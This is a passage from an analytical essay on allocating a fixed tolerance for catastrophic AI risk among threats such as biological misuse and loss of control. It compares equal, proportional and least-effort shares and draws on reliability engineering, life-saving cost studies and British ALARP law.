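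A more serious objection is that a threat's allowance grows when the threat becomes more dangerous. Suppose the developer trains its next model on more biological data and the baseline for biological misuse doubles to 800 points. The sum of the baselines rises to 1,120, so every risk must fall 11.2-fold. The share for biological misuse grows from 55.6 points to 71.4, while the share for loss of control shrinks from 13.9 to 8.9, although nothing about that threat has changed. The biology team needs 6.4 more effort units, and the control team needs 38.2 more.

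Other teams would therefore have to do most of the extra work created by a decision about biology. Under equal shares, the biology team would have to halve its risk once more, which would take 10 units, and the other teams would be unaffected. Under proportional shares, a team could also get a larger share by overestimating its baseline risk.

### Which baseline

Under a proportional rule, the baseline determines each threat's share. For an AI system, "baseline" can mean at least three things: the risk before any safeguards, the risk with existing safeguards, or the increase in risk over the developer's previous model.

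Suppose the figures in the worked example are risks before any safeguards, and the developer already has filters that reduce biological misuse to 50 points. Suppose also that the previous model, without safeguards, posed risks of 300, 140, 60 and 20 points. Each entry below gives the baseline in points, then the resulting share.

| Threat | Before any safeguards | With present safeguards | Increase over previous model |
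|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | 400 → 55.6 | 50 → 13.5 | 100 → 50 |
| Cyber misuse | 200 → 27.8 | 200 → 54.1 | 60 → 30 |
| Loss of control | 100 → 13.9 | 100 → 27.0 | 40 → 20 |
| Chemical misuse | 20 → 2.8 | 20 → 5.4 | 0 → 0 |
| Sum of baselines | 720 | 370 | 200 |

If the baseline leaves out all safeguards, the biology team is already 5.6 points below its share. With the present filters included in the baseline, the team still has to halve its risk almost twice, because its earlier reductions in risk shrink its share by three quarters. Including the filters also nearly doubles the share of the cyber team, which has done nothing so far.

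Hardware engineers do count existing protection. In one *MIL-HDBK-338-1A* example, a built-in spare lowers a subsystem's effective failure rate from 30,000 to about 18,000 per million hours. The handbook bases the allocation on the lower figure, which gives the subsystem about 34% of the permitted failure rate instead of 46%. This makes sense when one design team plans all the spares and wants realistic targets. It works less well for a developer whose teams add safeguards at different times, because a team that acts early gets a stricter limit.

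Basing shares on the increase in risk over the previous model gives the strangest result. The risk from chemical misuse has not grown, so its limit is zero. If that limit applies to the whole chemical risk, no team could meet it. If it applies only to the increase, the developer may add up to 100 points of risk with every new model, so its accepted risk could reach 500 points after five models, five times the total tolerance.

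A developer that wants proportional shares would do best to calculate them from the risk before any safeguards, and to use the risk with present safeguards only to estimate what the next reduction will cost. It can estimate the risk before safeguards partly by testing the model with its filters switched off. This test can't reverse a decision to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so the developer would also have to decide whether such choices count as safeguards or as part of the model.

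## Equalising the marginal cost of risk reduction

Neither equal nor proportional shares depend on how much effort it takes to reduce each risk. Under both rules, the developer in the worked example could therefore save effort by allowing more risk from loss of control and less from biological misuse. Whenever two threats have different marginal costs of risk reduction, the developer can save effort by moving allowance to the one with the higher marginal cost. Each move narrows the gap between them, because marginal cost rises as a risk falls. The saving ends only when the marginal cost is the same for every threat, and that division meets the total tolerance with the least effort.

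### Deriving the condition

Let Cᵢ(bᵢ) be the effort needed to bring threat i from its baseline down to its share bᵢ. The developer wants to minimise the total effort, and the shares must add up to T − R, the total tolerance minus the reserve.

The standard tool for such a problem is a Lagrange multiplier, which turns the constraint into a price. Let μ be the price of one point of tolerance, in effort units, and add the price of any excess over the total to the cost:

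L = C₁(b₁) + … + Cₙ(bₙ) + μ × (b₁ + … + bₙ + R − T).

At the cheapest division, a very small change in any one share leaves L unchanged. The derivative of L with respect to each share is therefore zero:

dCᵢ/dbᵢ + μ = 0, which means −dCᵢ/dbᵢ = μ.

The term −dCᵢ/dbᵢ is the marginal cost of threat i, with a minus sign because cost falls as the share grows. It must equal μ, which has no subscript, so the marginal cost must be the same for every threat. μ is also roughly the effort the developer would save if its total tolerance were one point larger.

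No share should exceed its threat's baseline, because allowing more risk than the threat poses saves the team nothing. With the added condition bᵢ ≤ rᵢ, each threat's share is either below its baseline, with a marginal cost of exactly μ, or equal to its baseline, because removing even the first point of risk would cost at least μ.

The derivation depends on marginal cost rising as risk falls. If a large initial investment makes later reductions cheaper, as an expensive monitoring system might, the division that equalises marginal costs can be the most expensive one instead of the cheapest. The developer would then spend less by concentrating on fewer threats.

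### The cheapest split of the worked example

In the worked example, each halving of a threat costs the same as the one before. If hᵢ is the cost per halving, the marginal cost at a level of bᵢ points is

hᵢ / (bᵢ × ln 2), or about 1.44 × hᵢ / bᵢ.

This is the same for every threat only if each share is proportional to its cost per halving:

bᵢ = (T − R) × hᵢ / (h₁ + … + hₙ).

The size of a team's share does not depend on its baseline. For a team at 50 points, the next halving costs the same and removes the same 25 points whether the team started at 400 points or at 60. The baseline does determine how much work the team has to do to reach its share.

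The four costs per halving add up to 100 units and the tolerance is 100 points, so each share numerically equals its cost per halving. The last three columns give the marginal cost under each rule, in effort units per point. Entries are rounded.

| Threat | Cheapest share (points) | Cost (effort units) | Marginal cost, cheapest split | Marginal cost, equal shares | Marginal cost, proportional shares |
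|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | 10 | 53.2 | 1.44 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Cyber misuse | 20 | 66.4 | 1.44 | 1.15 | 1.04 |
| Loss of control | 60 | 44.2 | 1.44 | 3.46 | 6.23 |
| Chemical misuse | 10 | 10.0 | 1.44 | 0.72 | 5.19 |
| Sum | 100 | 173.9 | | | |

Under this rule, the developer needs 173.9 effort units, compared with 220 for equal shares and 284.8 for proportional shares. If it used 220 units instead, it could reduce the total risk to about 73 points, compared with 95 under equal shares.

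Under this split, loss of control makes up 60% of the remaining risk, although it was only 14% of the baseline. Many people would find that hard to accept, probably because they consider a permanent loss of control worse than the other catastrophes. The example assumes all four are equally bad. A developer that thinks loss of control is twice as bad as the others can count its probability double, so its 60 points allow only 30 points of actual probability. The control team then has to halve its risk once more, which raises the total cost by 60 units to 233.9 but doesn't change the other shares.

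A growing threat also affects the other teams less than it does under proportional shares. When the baseline for biological misuse doubled to 800 points, proportional shares required 38.2 more units from the control team. Equalising marginal costs requires one more halving from the biology team, at 10 units, and nothing more from the other teams. The division is also less sensitive to how the developer lists the threats. If the developer splits biological misuse into viruses and bacteria, the other shares stay the same as long as the two new costs per halving add up to the old one.

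The limit on shares has no effect when the total tolerance is 100 points, but it would at 200. The formula would then give loss of control 120 points, more than its baseline of 100. The developer would leave that threat at 100 and divide the other 100 points among the remaining three, giving 25 to biological misuse, 50 to cyber misuse and 25 to chemical misuse. Chemical misuse would then exceed its baseline of 20, so the developer would leave it at 20. Biological and cyber misuse would get 26.7 and 53.3 of the remaining 80 points, and only the teams responsible for those two threats would need to reduce risk.

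### When equal or proportional shares are cheapest

Both simpler rules are special cases of this one. If every threat has the same cost per halving, the formula reduces to an equal share, (T − R) / n. If the cost per halving is proportional to the baseline, the formula gives proportional shares.

A developer that chooses one of the simpler rules to save effort is therefore making an assumption about costs. With equal shares, it assumes that halving the risk of losing control of a model is no harder than halving the risk of chemical misuse. With proportional shares, it assumes that halving the risk of biological misuse costs 20 times as much as halving the risk of chemical misuse, because the baseline is 20 times as high. That seems unlikely, since much the same filters and monitoring would work against both. A developer may still prefer a simpler rule for other reasons, such as equal shares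 being easy to audit.

### Albert's method in reliability engineering

Reliability engineers have looked for the least costly allocation since at least the 1950s. One well-known procedure is often called Albert's method, after a 1958 report by Albert, and the Department of Defense includes it in its 1998 handbook as the "minimization of effort algorithm". It applies to subsystems in series whose combined reliability is too low. The engineer has to decide which subsystems to improve, and by how much, to minimise the total effort.

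The procedure raises the least reliable subsystems to a common level and leaves the others alone. To find that level, the engineer lists the subsystems from least to most reliable. For each position j in the list, the engineer calculates the reliability that the worst j subsystems would each need if all the others stayed as they are:

rⱼ = (R* / product of the reliabilities of the others)^(1/j),

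where R* is the required system reliability. The common level is rⱼ for the largest j at which subsystem j still falls short of rⱼ.

In the handbook's example, subsystems A, B and C have reliabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.85, which multiply to 0.612, and the system needs 0.70. Improving only B would mean raising it to 0.915. Improving B and C to the same level would mean raising both to 0.882. A common level for all three would be 0.888, which A already exceeds. The engineer therefore raises B and C to 0.882 and leaves A unchanged.

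Albert's method follows the same logic as the Lagrange condition and can also leave some parts unchanged. But it assumes that every subsystem has the same effort function, so raising reliability from 0.80 to 0.85 takes the same work in a transmitter as in a coder. The Department of Defense warns that the result is a minimum only if such assumptions hold, "which may not be possible".

With that assumption, the method amounts to equal shares, with any unused part of a share reassigned to the other threats. In the worked example, chemical misuse would stay at its baseline of 20 points, and the other three threats would divide the remaining 80 equally, at 26.7 each. With the example's actual costs per halving, this allocation takes 211.6 effort units, 8.4 fewer than plain equal shares, because it reassigns the 5 points that chemical misuse left unused. Taking account of the different costs per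 halving saves another 37.7 units.

### Other cost shapes

A constant cost per halving may be too optimistic. Suppose that the cost of bringing a threat from r to b is instead

cost = k × (1/b − 1/r),

where k is a constant for each threat. Each halving now costs twice as much as the last. Testing behaves roughly like this: to show that a safeguard fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a team needs about ten times as many trials as it needs to show that the safeguard fails less than once in 100.

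The marginal cost is k/b², so total cost is lowest when each threat's share is proportional to the square root of its k. A threat with four times the k of another gets twice the share.

Costs could also be linear, so that every point removed from a threat costs the same amount, m:

cost = m × (r − b).

The developer then can't equalise marginal costs, because each threat's marginal cost is constant. It should remove all the risk from the threat with the lowest m, then from the threat with the next-lowest m, and so on until the total risk falls to the acceptable level. At most one threat will have only part of its risk removed.

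For a fair comparison, we can set k and m so that the first halving of each threat costs as much as in the original example. The cheapest shares, in points, are then as follows.

| Threat | Every halving costs the same | Each halving costs twice the last | Every point costs the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | 10 | 29.0 | 0 |
| Cyber misuse | 20 | 29.0 | 0 |
| Loss of control | 60 | 35.5 | 100 |
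| Chemical misuse | 10 | 6.5 | 0 |
| Total cost (effort units) | 173.9 | 375.6 | 80 |

With linear costs, the developer eliminates three threats completely and does nothing about loss of control. With any real safeguard, removing the last part of a risk costs more than removing the first, so a developer should distrust a linear estimate outside the range its evidence covers.

When each halving of a risk takes twice as much effort as the last, the shares are much closer to equal. The baselines also matter again, because k is the effort needed for the first halving multiplied by the baseline. Keeping the shares of 10, 20, 60 and 10 would then take 620 units of effort, compared with 470 for equal shares. To justify a very uneven division, a developer therefore needs to know how much effort the next halving takes and have some idea of how fast the effort rises after that, especially for biological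 misuse, where the uneven split requires a fortyfold reduction.

### Public spending on saving lives

Governments face a similar problem when they divide money among safety programs. Tengs, Adams and colleagues (1995), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness*, start from the same condition, that a country saves the most years of life for its money when an extra dollar has the same benefit in every program. They gathered published estimates for 587 measures in the United States, including vaccinations, car safety rules and limits on toxic chemicals, and converted each to a net cost per year of life saved.

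The costs ranged from below zero, for measures that save more money than they use, to over $10 billion per life-year saved. The median was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for injury prevention and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

In *Value of a Life*, Graham and Vaupel (1981) had already found large disparities among 57 programs. They also found that the policy conclusions usually stayed the same across a wide range of monetary values for a life. A developer with a fixed total tolerance doesn't need to put a value on avoiding a catastrophe at all, because it only has to compare one risk reduction with another. ALARP, by contrast, does require a judgment about what a reduction is worth.

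Tengs and Graham then estimated the loss of life from the uneven spending. Their 1996 study, *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving*, covers the 185 measures with national data on costs and effects. They added expert estimates of how widely each measure was in use and compared the existing pattern of spending with the best possible one. According to Tengs's summary for the NCPA, an American think tank, the measures cost about $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life, while the same money could have saved 1,230,000.

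The summary also describes moving money between two programs. Controlling radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants costs $5.4 million for each year of life saved, while screening black newborns for sickle cell disease costs $236. Moving $45,000 a year from emission controls to screening would save 192 years of life among the newborns and lose less than a hundredth of a year among people exposed to the emissions.

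Tengs also took ten of the measures, which together cost about $210 million a year, and reallocated that sum under four different rules.

| How the $210 million is spent | Years of life saved annually |
|---|---|
| Existing pattern | 7,645 |
| Measures that affect the most people first | 8,999 |
| Measures that save the most life-years first | 8,357 |
| Measures with the lowest total cost first | 8,367 |
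| Measures with the lowest cost per life-year first | 9,325 |

Ranking measures by cost per life-year gives the best result, 22% above the existing pattern but only about 4% above ranking by the number of people affected, so a crude rule can come close by luck. The calculation treats costs as linear and funds each measure fully before going on to the next. The money runs out partway through funding heart transplants, when 61% of the patients who need one get one.

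The wide range of costs per life-year is weaker evidence of waste than it looks, because the figures are averages for whole programs, while the efficiency condition applies to the next dollar. Averages also differ in the worked example's least-effort split. The biology team uses about 0.14 effort units per point removed and the control team uses 1.1, eight times as much, yet no swap between them would reduce the total effort. Differences as large as those among the 587 measures are harder to explain this way, particularly for small programs that a government either adopts or doesn't.

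*Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (Heinzerling, 2002) is the most detailed criticism of the two studies. Heinzerling is a law professor who had opposed Graham's appointment to head the White House office that reviews federal regulation. By then the second study was famous for estimating that better spending could save 60,200 more people a year, or keep the number saved the same and spend $31.1 billion less. Graham called the lost lives "statistical murder". The $31.1 billion saving exceeds the whole $21.4 billion, presumably because some measures save more money than they cost.

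Heinzerling's main objection is that the study reallocated money nobody was spending. Ninety of the 185 measures were environmental, and the Environmental Protection Agency had put only 11 of them into effect, leaving 79. Tengs replied that the study treated only 20 of the 185 measures as entirely unimplemented. The study must therefore have counted at least 59 environmental measures that the agency never put into effect as partly in use, which let it "move" their costs to better programs. Tengs explained that experts thought some implementation might occur without regulation. Heinzerling considers it implausible that companies would voluntarily pay for such expensive controls, and she seems right, at least without evidence that they did. In the first study, the most expensive measure, at $99 billion per life-year, was a limit on chloroform from paper mills that no agency had proposed.

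She also found that the studies counted some measures more than once. The first study lists controls on arsenic from glass factories at both $2.3 million and $51 million per life-year, because two analysts had estimated the cost of the same measure. Choosing the lower estimate would not actually save money.

She also objects that the studies leave out nonfatal illness and damage to ecosystems, and that they discount future years of life by 5% annually, so that a death 30 years from now counts as less than a quarter of a death today. Both choices make controlling toxic substances look worse, the second because cancer usually takes decades to develop.

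These criticisms make the figure of 60,200 lives unreliable, but they don't refute the principle. Heinzerling's own account suggests that the largest gains had little to do with environmental regulation. More than half of the potential to save lives came from medicine, and less than 2% came from reallocating money within the Environmental Protection Agency.

An AI developer could easily make the same mistakes. If the control team never planned to build an expensive safeguard, cancelling it frees no staff for the biology team. If two teams estimate the cost of the same safeguard and get different answers, the gap reflects uncertainty, not an opportunity to save. A developer does have an advantage over a country, because a single management controls all the safety teams and can move resources between them. But it can move money more easily than expertise, since a pathogen specialist can't readily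 take over network security work.

### What counts as a cost

To apply the rule, a developer has to put staff time, money, delay and lost usefulness on one scale. Only the ratios of costs between threats have to be right, because doubling every cost leaves each threat's share of the risk unchanged. Errors in those ratios will distort the division.

Lost usefulness may well be the largest item. Campos and colleagues point out that developers have few safeguards against the most consequential risks, so the main thing they can vary is often the model's capabilities. Reducing the risk then means training a less capable model or withholding some of what it can do. A filter against biological misuse can have a similar but smaller effect if it also blocks questions from vaccine researchers.

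Campos and colleagues propose that developers consider the expected benefits of each capability when they allocate a risk budget. Counting lost usefulness as a cost also makes this proposal more precise. Suppose the 20 effort units per halving for cyber misuse cover only staff and money, and each halving also blocks legitimate security work worth another 20 units to users. The cost per halving is then 40 units, and the share for cyber misuse rises from 20 points to 33.3. Loss of control falls to 50 points, and biological and chemical misuse fall to 8.3 each. Cyber misuse gets a larger share because the coding model is valuable, as Campos and colleagues suggest.

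But how much extra risk a threat is allowed depends on how much of the capability's value the safeguards would destroy, not on the capability's total value. If the cyber team could reduce the risk by preventing theft of the model, customers would lose almost nothing, so even a very profitable coding model would not justify a larger share of the acceptable risk. Under the original proposal, a developer could still claim the larger share by pointing to the profits.

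The developer also has to decide whose losses to count. Since the public bears the risk, the developer should count what users and others lose, but not revenue that merely goes to a competitor. If a safeguard annoys customers and they switch to a rival's similar model, the developer loses revenue but the public loses little. The public loses much more if a filter stops a university laboratory from working on a vaccine, even though the developer may lose only one small subscription. A company will find these losses difficult to count, because it knows its own revenue far better than the value of research that didn't happen.

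Delay is hard to assign to a single threat. If the cyber team needs three months to finish its safeguards and the biology team needs two, the release is three months late, not five. The biology team's two months add nothing to the delay, so its marginal cost should include delay only if it becomes the slowest team. The formulas above can't represent this because they add up a separate cost for each threat.

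The cost of delay also depends on when work on a safeguard starts. A safeguard that would hold up a finished model for three months may cause no delay if a team starts on it a year earlier. Campos and colleagues recommend that developers do most of their risk management before the final training run, including the risk models, the thresholds and forecasts of which safeguards they will need. A developer that calculates its shares just before release will find some reductions much more expensive than if it had started earlier, and the rule will give more of the tolerance to the threats the developer neglected during planning.

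## What ALARP requires and how it differs from a budget

A developer that equalises marginal costs under a fixed limit on total risk can stop reducing risk once it meets the limit, but the British ALARP duty applies however small the risk already is.

### The legal test

The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Asquith weighed the risk against the sacrifice, in "money, time or trouble", needed to avert it. The mine owner has a defence only if it can show that the sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. Lord Justice Tucker added that cost carries less weight as the risk grows.

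Britain's main workplace safety law, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Act, treats this phrase and ALARP as the same test. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a company adopts a safety measure only if the benefits exceed the costs. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that under ALARP the company must adopt the measure unless the costs are grossly disproportionate to the benefits, so it may have to pay several times what the risk reduction is worth.

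In most cases, inspectors compare a company's safeguards with recognised good practice and no calculation is needed. HSE warns, however, that even a practice used throughout an industry may not be good. Where a technology is too new to have relevant good practice, the company has to follow existing practice where it applies and then weigh each further measure from first principles. A frontier AI developer would often be in this position, and it couldn't defend a weak safeguard by pointing out that its competitors have nothing better.

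HSE also ignores a firm's size and finances when it judges whether a measure is reasonably practicable, so a small AI developer could not cite a lack of money to justify weaker safeguards than a large developer's.

### The three bands and their limits

HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) divides risks into three bands. It rules out "unacceptable" risks whatever their benefits, barring exceptional circumstances. People put up with "tolerable" risks for the sake of some benefit, provided the risks are as low as reasonably practicable. "Broadly acceptable" risks are comparable to risks people regard as trivial in daily life.

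For members of the public, the tolerable band runs from an annual risk of death of 1 in a million up to 1 in 10,000, the same limits given earlier for nuclear plants. For workers, the lower limit is also 1 in a million, but the upper limit is 1 in 1,000. HSE presents these figures as guidelines and says the upper limits "rarely bite" because most industries do much better. In construction, for example, the annual risk of death was about 1 in 21,000 in 1999/2000.

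Employers must still adopt any reasonably practicable measure when a risk is below the lower boundary, although HSE does not usually ask for further measures there.

Limits on individual risk are a poor guide to catastrophes. If an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would kill one person in every thousand, each person's annual risk is only 1 in a million. But in a country the size of Britain, the event would kill nearly 70,000 people. HSE therefore has a separate limit for major industrial sites, where it treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. That limit equals 20 points in the worked example. The example's total tolerance of 100 points is five times as lenient, even though the harm may be far worse.

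HSE based this limit on the risk that ministers judged barely tolerable at the Canvey Island chemical and fuel installations on the Thames. It cautions that the figure may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam. The same caution would apply to AI, but a developer that accepts a higher figure should explain why.

### One decision with numbers

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through the case of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. HSE values each death prevented at £1,336,800 in 2003 prices and each injury at a smaller sum, which puts the total harm at about £37.1 million. The explosion has a probability of 1 in 100,000 per year and the plant will run for another 25 years. Eliminating the risk is therefore worth

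£37.1 million × 1/100,000 × 25 = about £9,283.

The company then multiplies this benefit by a "disproportion factor", the highest ratio of cost to benefit that isn't grossly disproportionate. HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely here and expects the company to justify anything lower. With a factor of 10, the company might have to spend up to about £93,000.

Suppose a pressure-relief system would cost £30,000 and halve the risk. The benefit is half of £9,283, or about £4,642, so the cost is 6.5 times the benefit. That ratio is below 10, so the company must install the system.

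A second measure would remove the other half of the risk for £60,000, which is 12.9 times its benefit. This ratio exceeds the disproportion factor, but HSE notes that the inputs to such calculations can be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and that exceeding the disproportion factor by less than this is not a compelling reason to reject a measure. Unless the company has already used pessimistic inputs, it would need a ratio of about 30 to make a convincing case for rejecting the measure.

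Together, the two measures cost £90,000 and have benefits worth £9,283, a ratio of 9.7, so they pass as a package. HSE's inspectors are supposed to compare each option with the present situation and require the option or combination that leaves the lowest risk without a grossly disproportionate cost. Read literally, this tests the package's average ratio of cost to benefit, so a package can pass even when the ratio for its last part is well above the limit.

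HSE has no formula for the factor, which is a matter of judgment. Its nuclear inspectors start from figures submitted to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

HSE's rules on costs would also need changing for AI. HSE lets a company count its own continuing loss of production but not costs that fall on the public. In the earlier case of a filter that stops vaccine research, the developer could count its lost subscription revenue but not the public's loss of a vaccine. The test would then require some filters that do more harm than good. The UK government sees a similar problem in nuclear regulation and plans, in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), to let the nuclear regulator consider effects on the climate, economic growth and national security, which it cannot do at present.

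### When ALARP equalises marginal cost

Let v be the value of removing one point of risk, measured in units of effort, and let F be the disproportion factor. A developer that applies ALARP in small steps keeps reducing the risk from each threat until the effort needed to remove another point reaches F × v. If v and F are the same for every threat, this stopping point is also the same, and the developer reaches its total risk with the least possible effort.

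In the worked example, the marginal cost is 1.44 × h / b, where h is the cost per halving and b the remaining risk. Each threat therefore ends at

b = 1.44 × h / (F × v),

or stays at its baseline if that is lower. Suppose that removing one point is worth one effort unit. The table gives the remaining risk in points for four factors. A factor of 1 corresponds to ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

| Factor | Biological misuse | Cyber misuse | Loss of control | Chemical misuse | Total risk | Cost (effort units) |
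|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.4 | 28.9 | 86.6 | 14.4 | 144.3 | 121.0 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 14.4 | 43.3 | 7.2 | 72.1 | 221.0 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 9.6 | 28.9 | 4.8 | 48.1 | 279.5 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 8.7 | 1.4 | 14.4 | 453.2 |

Each threat's share of the total is the same in every row, but the total varies tenfold. These factors all fall within the range in HSE's guidance, so a developer could honestly claim to follow ALARP at almost any of these levels. An outsider would need to know both v and F to check the claim.

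HSE, however, expects the factor F to rise with the risk. Suppose a developer makes F proportional to each threat's remaining risk and scales it so that the remaining risks total 100 points. Each threat's share is then proportional to the square root of the cost of halving its risk. Biological and chemical misuse end at 17.1 points each, cyber misuse at 24.1 and loss of control at 41.8. If F is 2 for biological misuse, it is about 4.9 for loss of control.

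This division takes 184.4 effort units, 10.5 more than the division that takes the least. The developer spends more effort per point on reducing loss of control only because more of that risk remains. HSE defends a rising factor as a bias towards safety that also compensates for imprecise estimates. That defence works well for a worker who faces one concentrated danger, but less well for four threats that endanger the same people equally, because the public gains the same from each point removed, whichever threat it comes from.

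A factor that rises with risk also makes the result depend on the list of threats, as equal shares do. If the developer splits biological misuse into viruses and bacteria, each entry carries less risk and gets a lower factor. HSE's guidance tells employers to assess the "full picture" and not each hazard in isolation, so a developer could avoid this problem by basing a single factor on the total risk from its system. The factor would still rise with that risk, but both the factor and the final marginal cost would be the same for every threat.

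In practice, companies assess measures one at a time, and different teams may value the same harm differently. ORR, Britain's rail regulator, requires companies to judge proportionality separately for each activity. If a precaution is proportionate for one piece of equipment, the company must adopt it, even if owning many similar pieces makes the total bill large. Marginal costs can still be equal under this rule, but nobody has to compare the precaution with what the same money could achieve elsewhere.

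### A ceiling with a duty beneath it

In the worked example, equal shares required nothing of the chemical team, but ALARP with a factor of 2 would require it to cut its 20 points to 7.2. The team could not object that it was within its limit, or that the developer as a whole was within the total tolerance, because ALARP has no total to use up.

Writing on AI risk management has tended to favour the budget approach. Campos and colleagues let developers "spend" a risk budget up to its limit. Ziosi and colleagues define risk mitigation as reducing risk until it becomes acceptable, which likewise lets a developer stop at that point. Under either approach, a company that has met the limit may add further safeguards but is not required to, even if they are cheap.

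ALARP alone has the opposite weakness. With a factor of 1, the developer in the table stops at 144.3 points, well above its tolerance, because further reductions seem too expensive. The two rules therefore work best together. British rules on hazardous substances already combined them when HSE published its 2001 framework. For some substances, employers had to keep exposure below a fixed maximum and then reduce it further as far as was reasonably practicable.

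A developer could do the same by comparing F × v with the marginal effort at which it just meets the total tolerance, which is 1.44 effort units per point in the example. It should keep reducing the risk from every threat until the marginal effort reaches the higher of the two values. If F × v is 1, the ceiling is the stricter requirement and the total risk is 100 points. If F × v is 3, ALARP is stricter and the total is 48.1 points.

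American nuclear regulators are moving away from this approach. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) describes a July 2026 proposal by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to abandon ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"), its long-standing duty to keep radiation doses as far below the limits as is reasonable. The agency would keep dose limits and require stricter protection as doses approach them. It considered and rejected a purely "go/no-go" system.

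The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compares ALARA to a rule that drivers on a road with a 55 mph limit must also drive as slowly as reasonably achievable. He argues in Federal News Network's *NRC seeks ‘clarity’ in revisiting decades-old radiation policies* (2026) that drivers, police officers and courts would all interpret such a rule differently. This is a fair objection to a duty without numbers, but a developer could answer much of it by publishing in advance the price per point it is prepared to pay.

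In WYSO's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, objects that without the rule, companies would lose an incentive to keep up protective practices. The nuclear industry replies that it won't let doses rise to the limits. The Los Angeles Times' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a landmark radiation* (2026) reports that work in areas of high radiation is slower and more expensive, which gives the industry a commercial reason to keep doses down. AI developers often have the opposite incentive, because they can use spare risk tolerance to release a more capable model or loosen a filter that annoys customers. They are therefore more likely to use all the risk a ceiling allows.

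Britain is keeping ALARP but trying to make it more precise. In late 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommended that the government, not individual regulators, define how much risk is tolerable. The government agreed that the nuclear industry had applied ALARP too cautiously. It promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for that industry, since no statute now defines the term. Wangmo's *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026) reports that by late September some promised clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late. HSE is separately reviewing its guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the principles behind the three bands.

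### When the harm is enormous

For AI catastrophes, the value placed on the harm avoided can dominate an ALARP calculation. The table below applies HSE's 2003 value for a death to catastrophes of different sizes. It shows the benefit of removing one point of risk for one year, and the most a developer might have to spend to remove it if the disproportion factor is 10.

| Deaths in the catastrophe | Benefit per point per year | Maximum cost per point per year |
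|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | £13,400 | £134,000 |
| 10 million | £134 million | £1.3 billion |
| 8 billion | £107 billion | £1.1 trillion |

If a catastrophe kills 1,000 people, the test is usable and not especially strict. The cost of a measure that needed a few extra engineers and removed only one point could well be grossly disproportionate. If a catastrophe kills everyone alive, hardly any cost would be grossly disproportionate, even before counting future generations. A developer that defines catastrophe as "at least 1,000 deaths" could therefore defend any row of the table, depending on how bad it expects a typical catastrophe to be.

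The largest values also make the test depend on probabilities that nobody can measure. If a safety measure reduced the annual risk of extinction by one in a billion, the developer might have to pay up to £107 million a year for it. Critics could propose any number of such measures, and the developer would have no evidence to refute the claimed reductions. HSE normally limits the duty to reasonably foreseeable causes of harm, but this limit would help the developer little, because HSE also expects operators of very hazardous sites to consider unlikely events with extreme consequences, such as severe earthquakes.

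Taken literally, the test might require a developer not to build the system at all. British regulators seldom face this problem because HSE accepts that if a business can't exist without a particular design, it only has to reduce the risks of that design, unless those risks are intolerable. For AI, the ceiling on tolerable risk would therefore determine whether a developer could proceed.

Even when its total risk is below the ceiling, a developer can apply part of ALARP without putting a price on extinction. It can note the most effort it already spends at the margin to remove a point of risk from any threat, and be willing to spend at least that much per point on every other threat. Suppose the developer in the example has met its total tolerance at a marginal effort of 1.44 units per point, and a researcher then finds a way to remove 5 points of biological risk for 2 units. The new measure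 takes only 0.4 units per point, so the developer can hardly call the effort disproportionate.

Under a budget, the developer could adopt the new safeguard and allow 5 more points of risk from loss of control, whereas ALARP would require it to keep the reduction in risk. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, guidance for inspectors of hazardous installations, treats relaxing a safeguard as exceptional and requires a reason, such as new evidence that a substance is much less toxic than previously thought.

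## Holding back a reserve for unidentified pathways

A developer can exceed its total tolerance, T, even if it never decides to relax a safeguard, because a catastrophe may come by a route that isn't on its list of threats. A developer that doubts that its list is complete can hold back a reserve, R, that no team may use, and divide only the remainder, T − R, among the threats it knows about.

### Missing threats and misjudged threats

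A developer can leave a threat off its list or underestimate one that is on it. These problems have different remedies, though people often propose a single "safety margin" for both.

Suppose the biology team in the worked example has a share of 10 points and suspects that the true risk could be twice its estimate. It should bring the estimate down to 5 points, which takes another 10 effort units. This margin for error applies to only one threat, and the team can shrink it by testing its safeguards better. The reserve should depend on how hard the developer has looked for threats it missed, so better biological tests are no reason to shrink it.

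A reserve for unidentified threats and a margin for error in the estimates of known threats can each cover a shortfall in the other. If biological risk turned out to be 10 points higher than estimated, a reserve of 20 points would absorb the error but leave only 10 points for unidentified threats. A developer that wants both kinds of protection has to set aside enough points for both.

### What a reserve costs

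Let ρ be the reserve as a fraction of the total tolerance. Under the cheapest split, the reserve multiplies every share by 1 − ρ. Every team then needs the same number of extra halvings, whatever its baseline, so the added cost is

(h₁ + … + hₙ) × log₂(1 / (1 − ρ)),

where the costs per halving, hᵢ, sum to 100 in the example.

| Reserve | Biological (points) | Cyber (points) | Control (points) | Chemical (points) | Added effort units | Total effort units |
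|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 | 60 | 10 | 0 | 173.9 |
| 20% | 8 | 16 | 48 | 8 | 32.2 | 206.1 |
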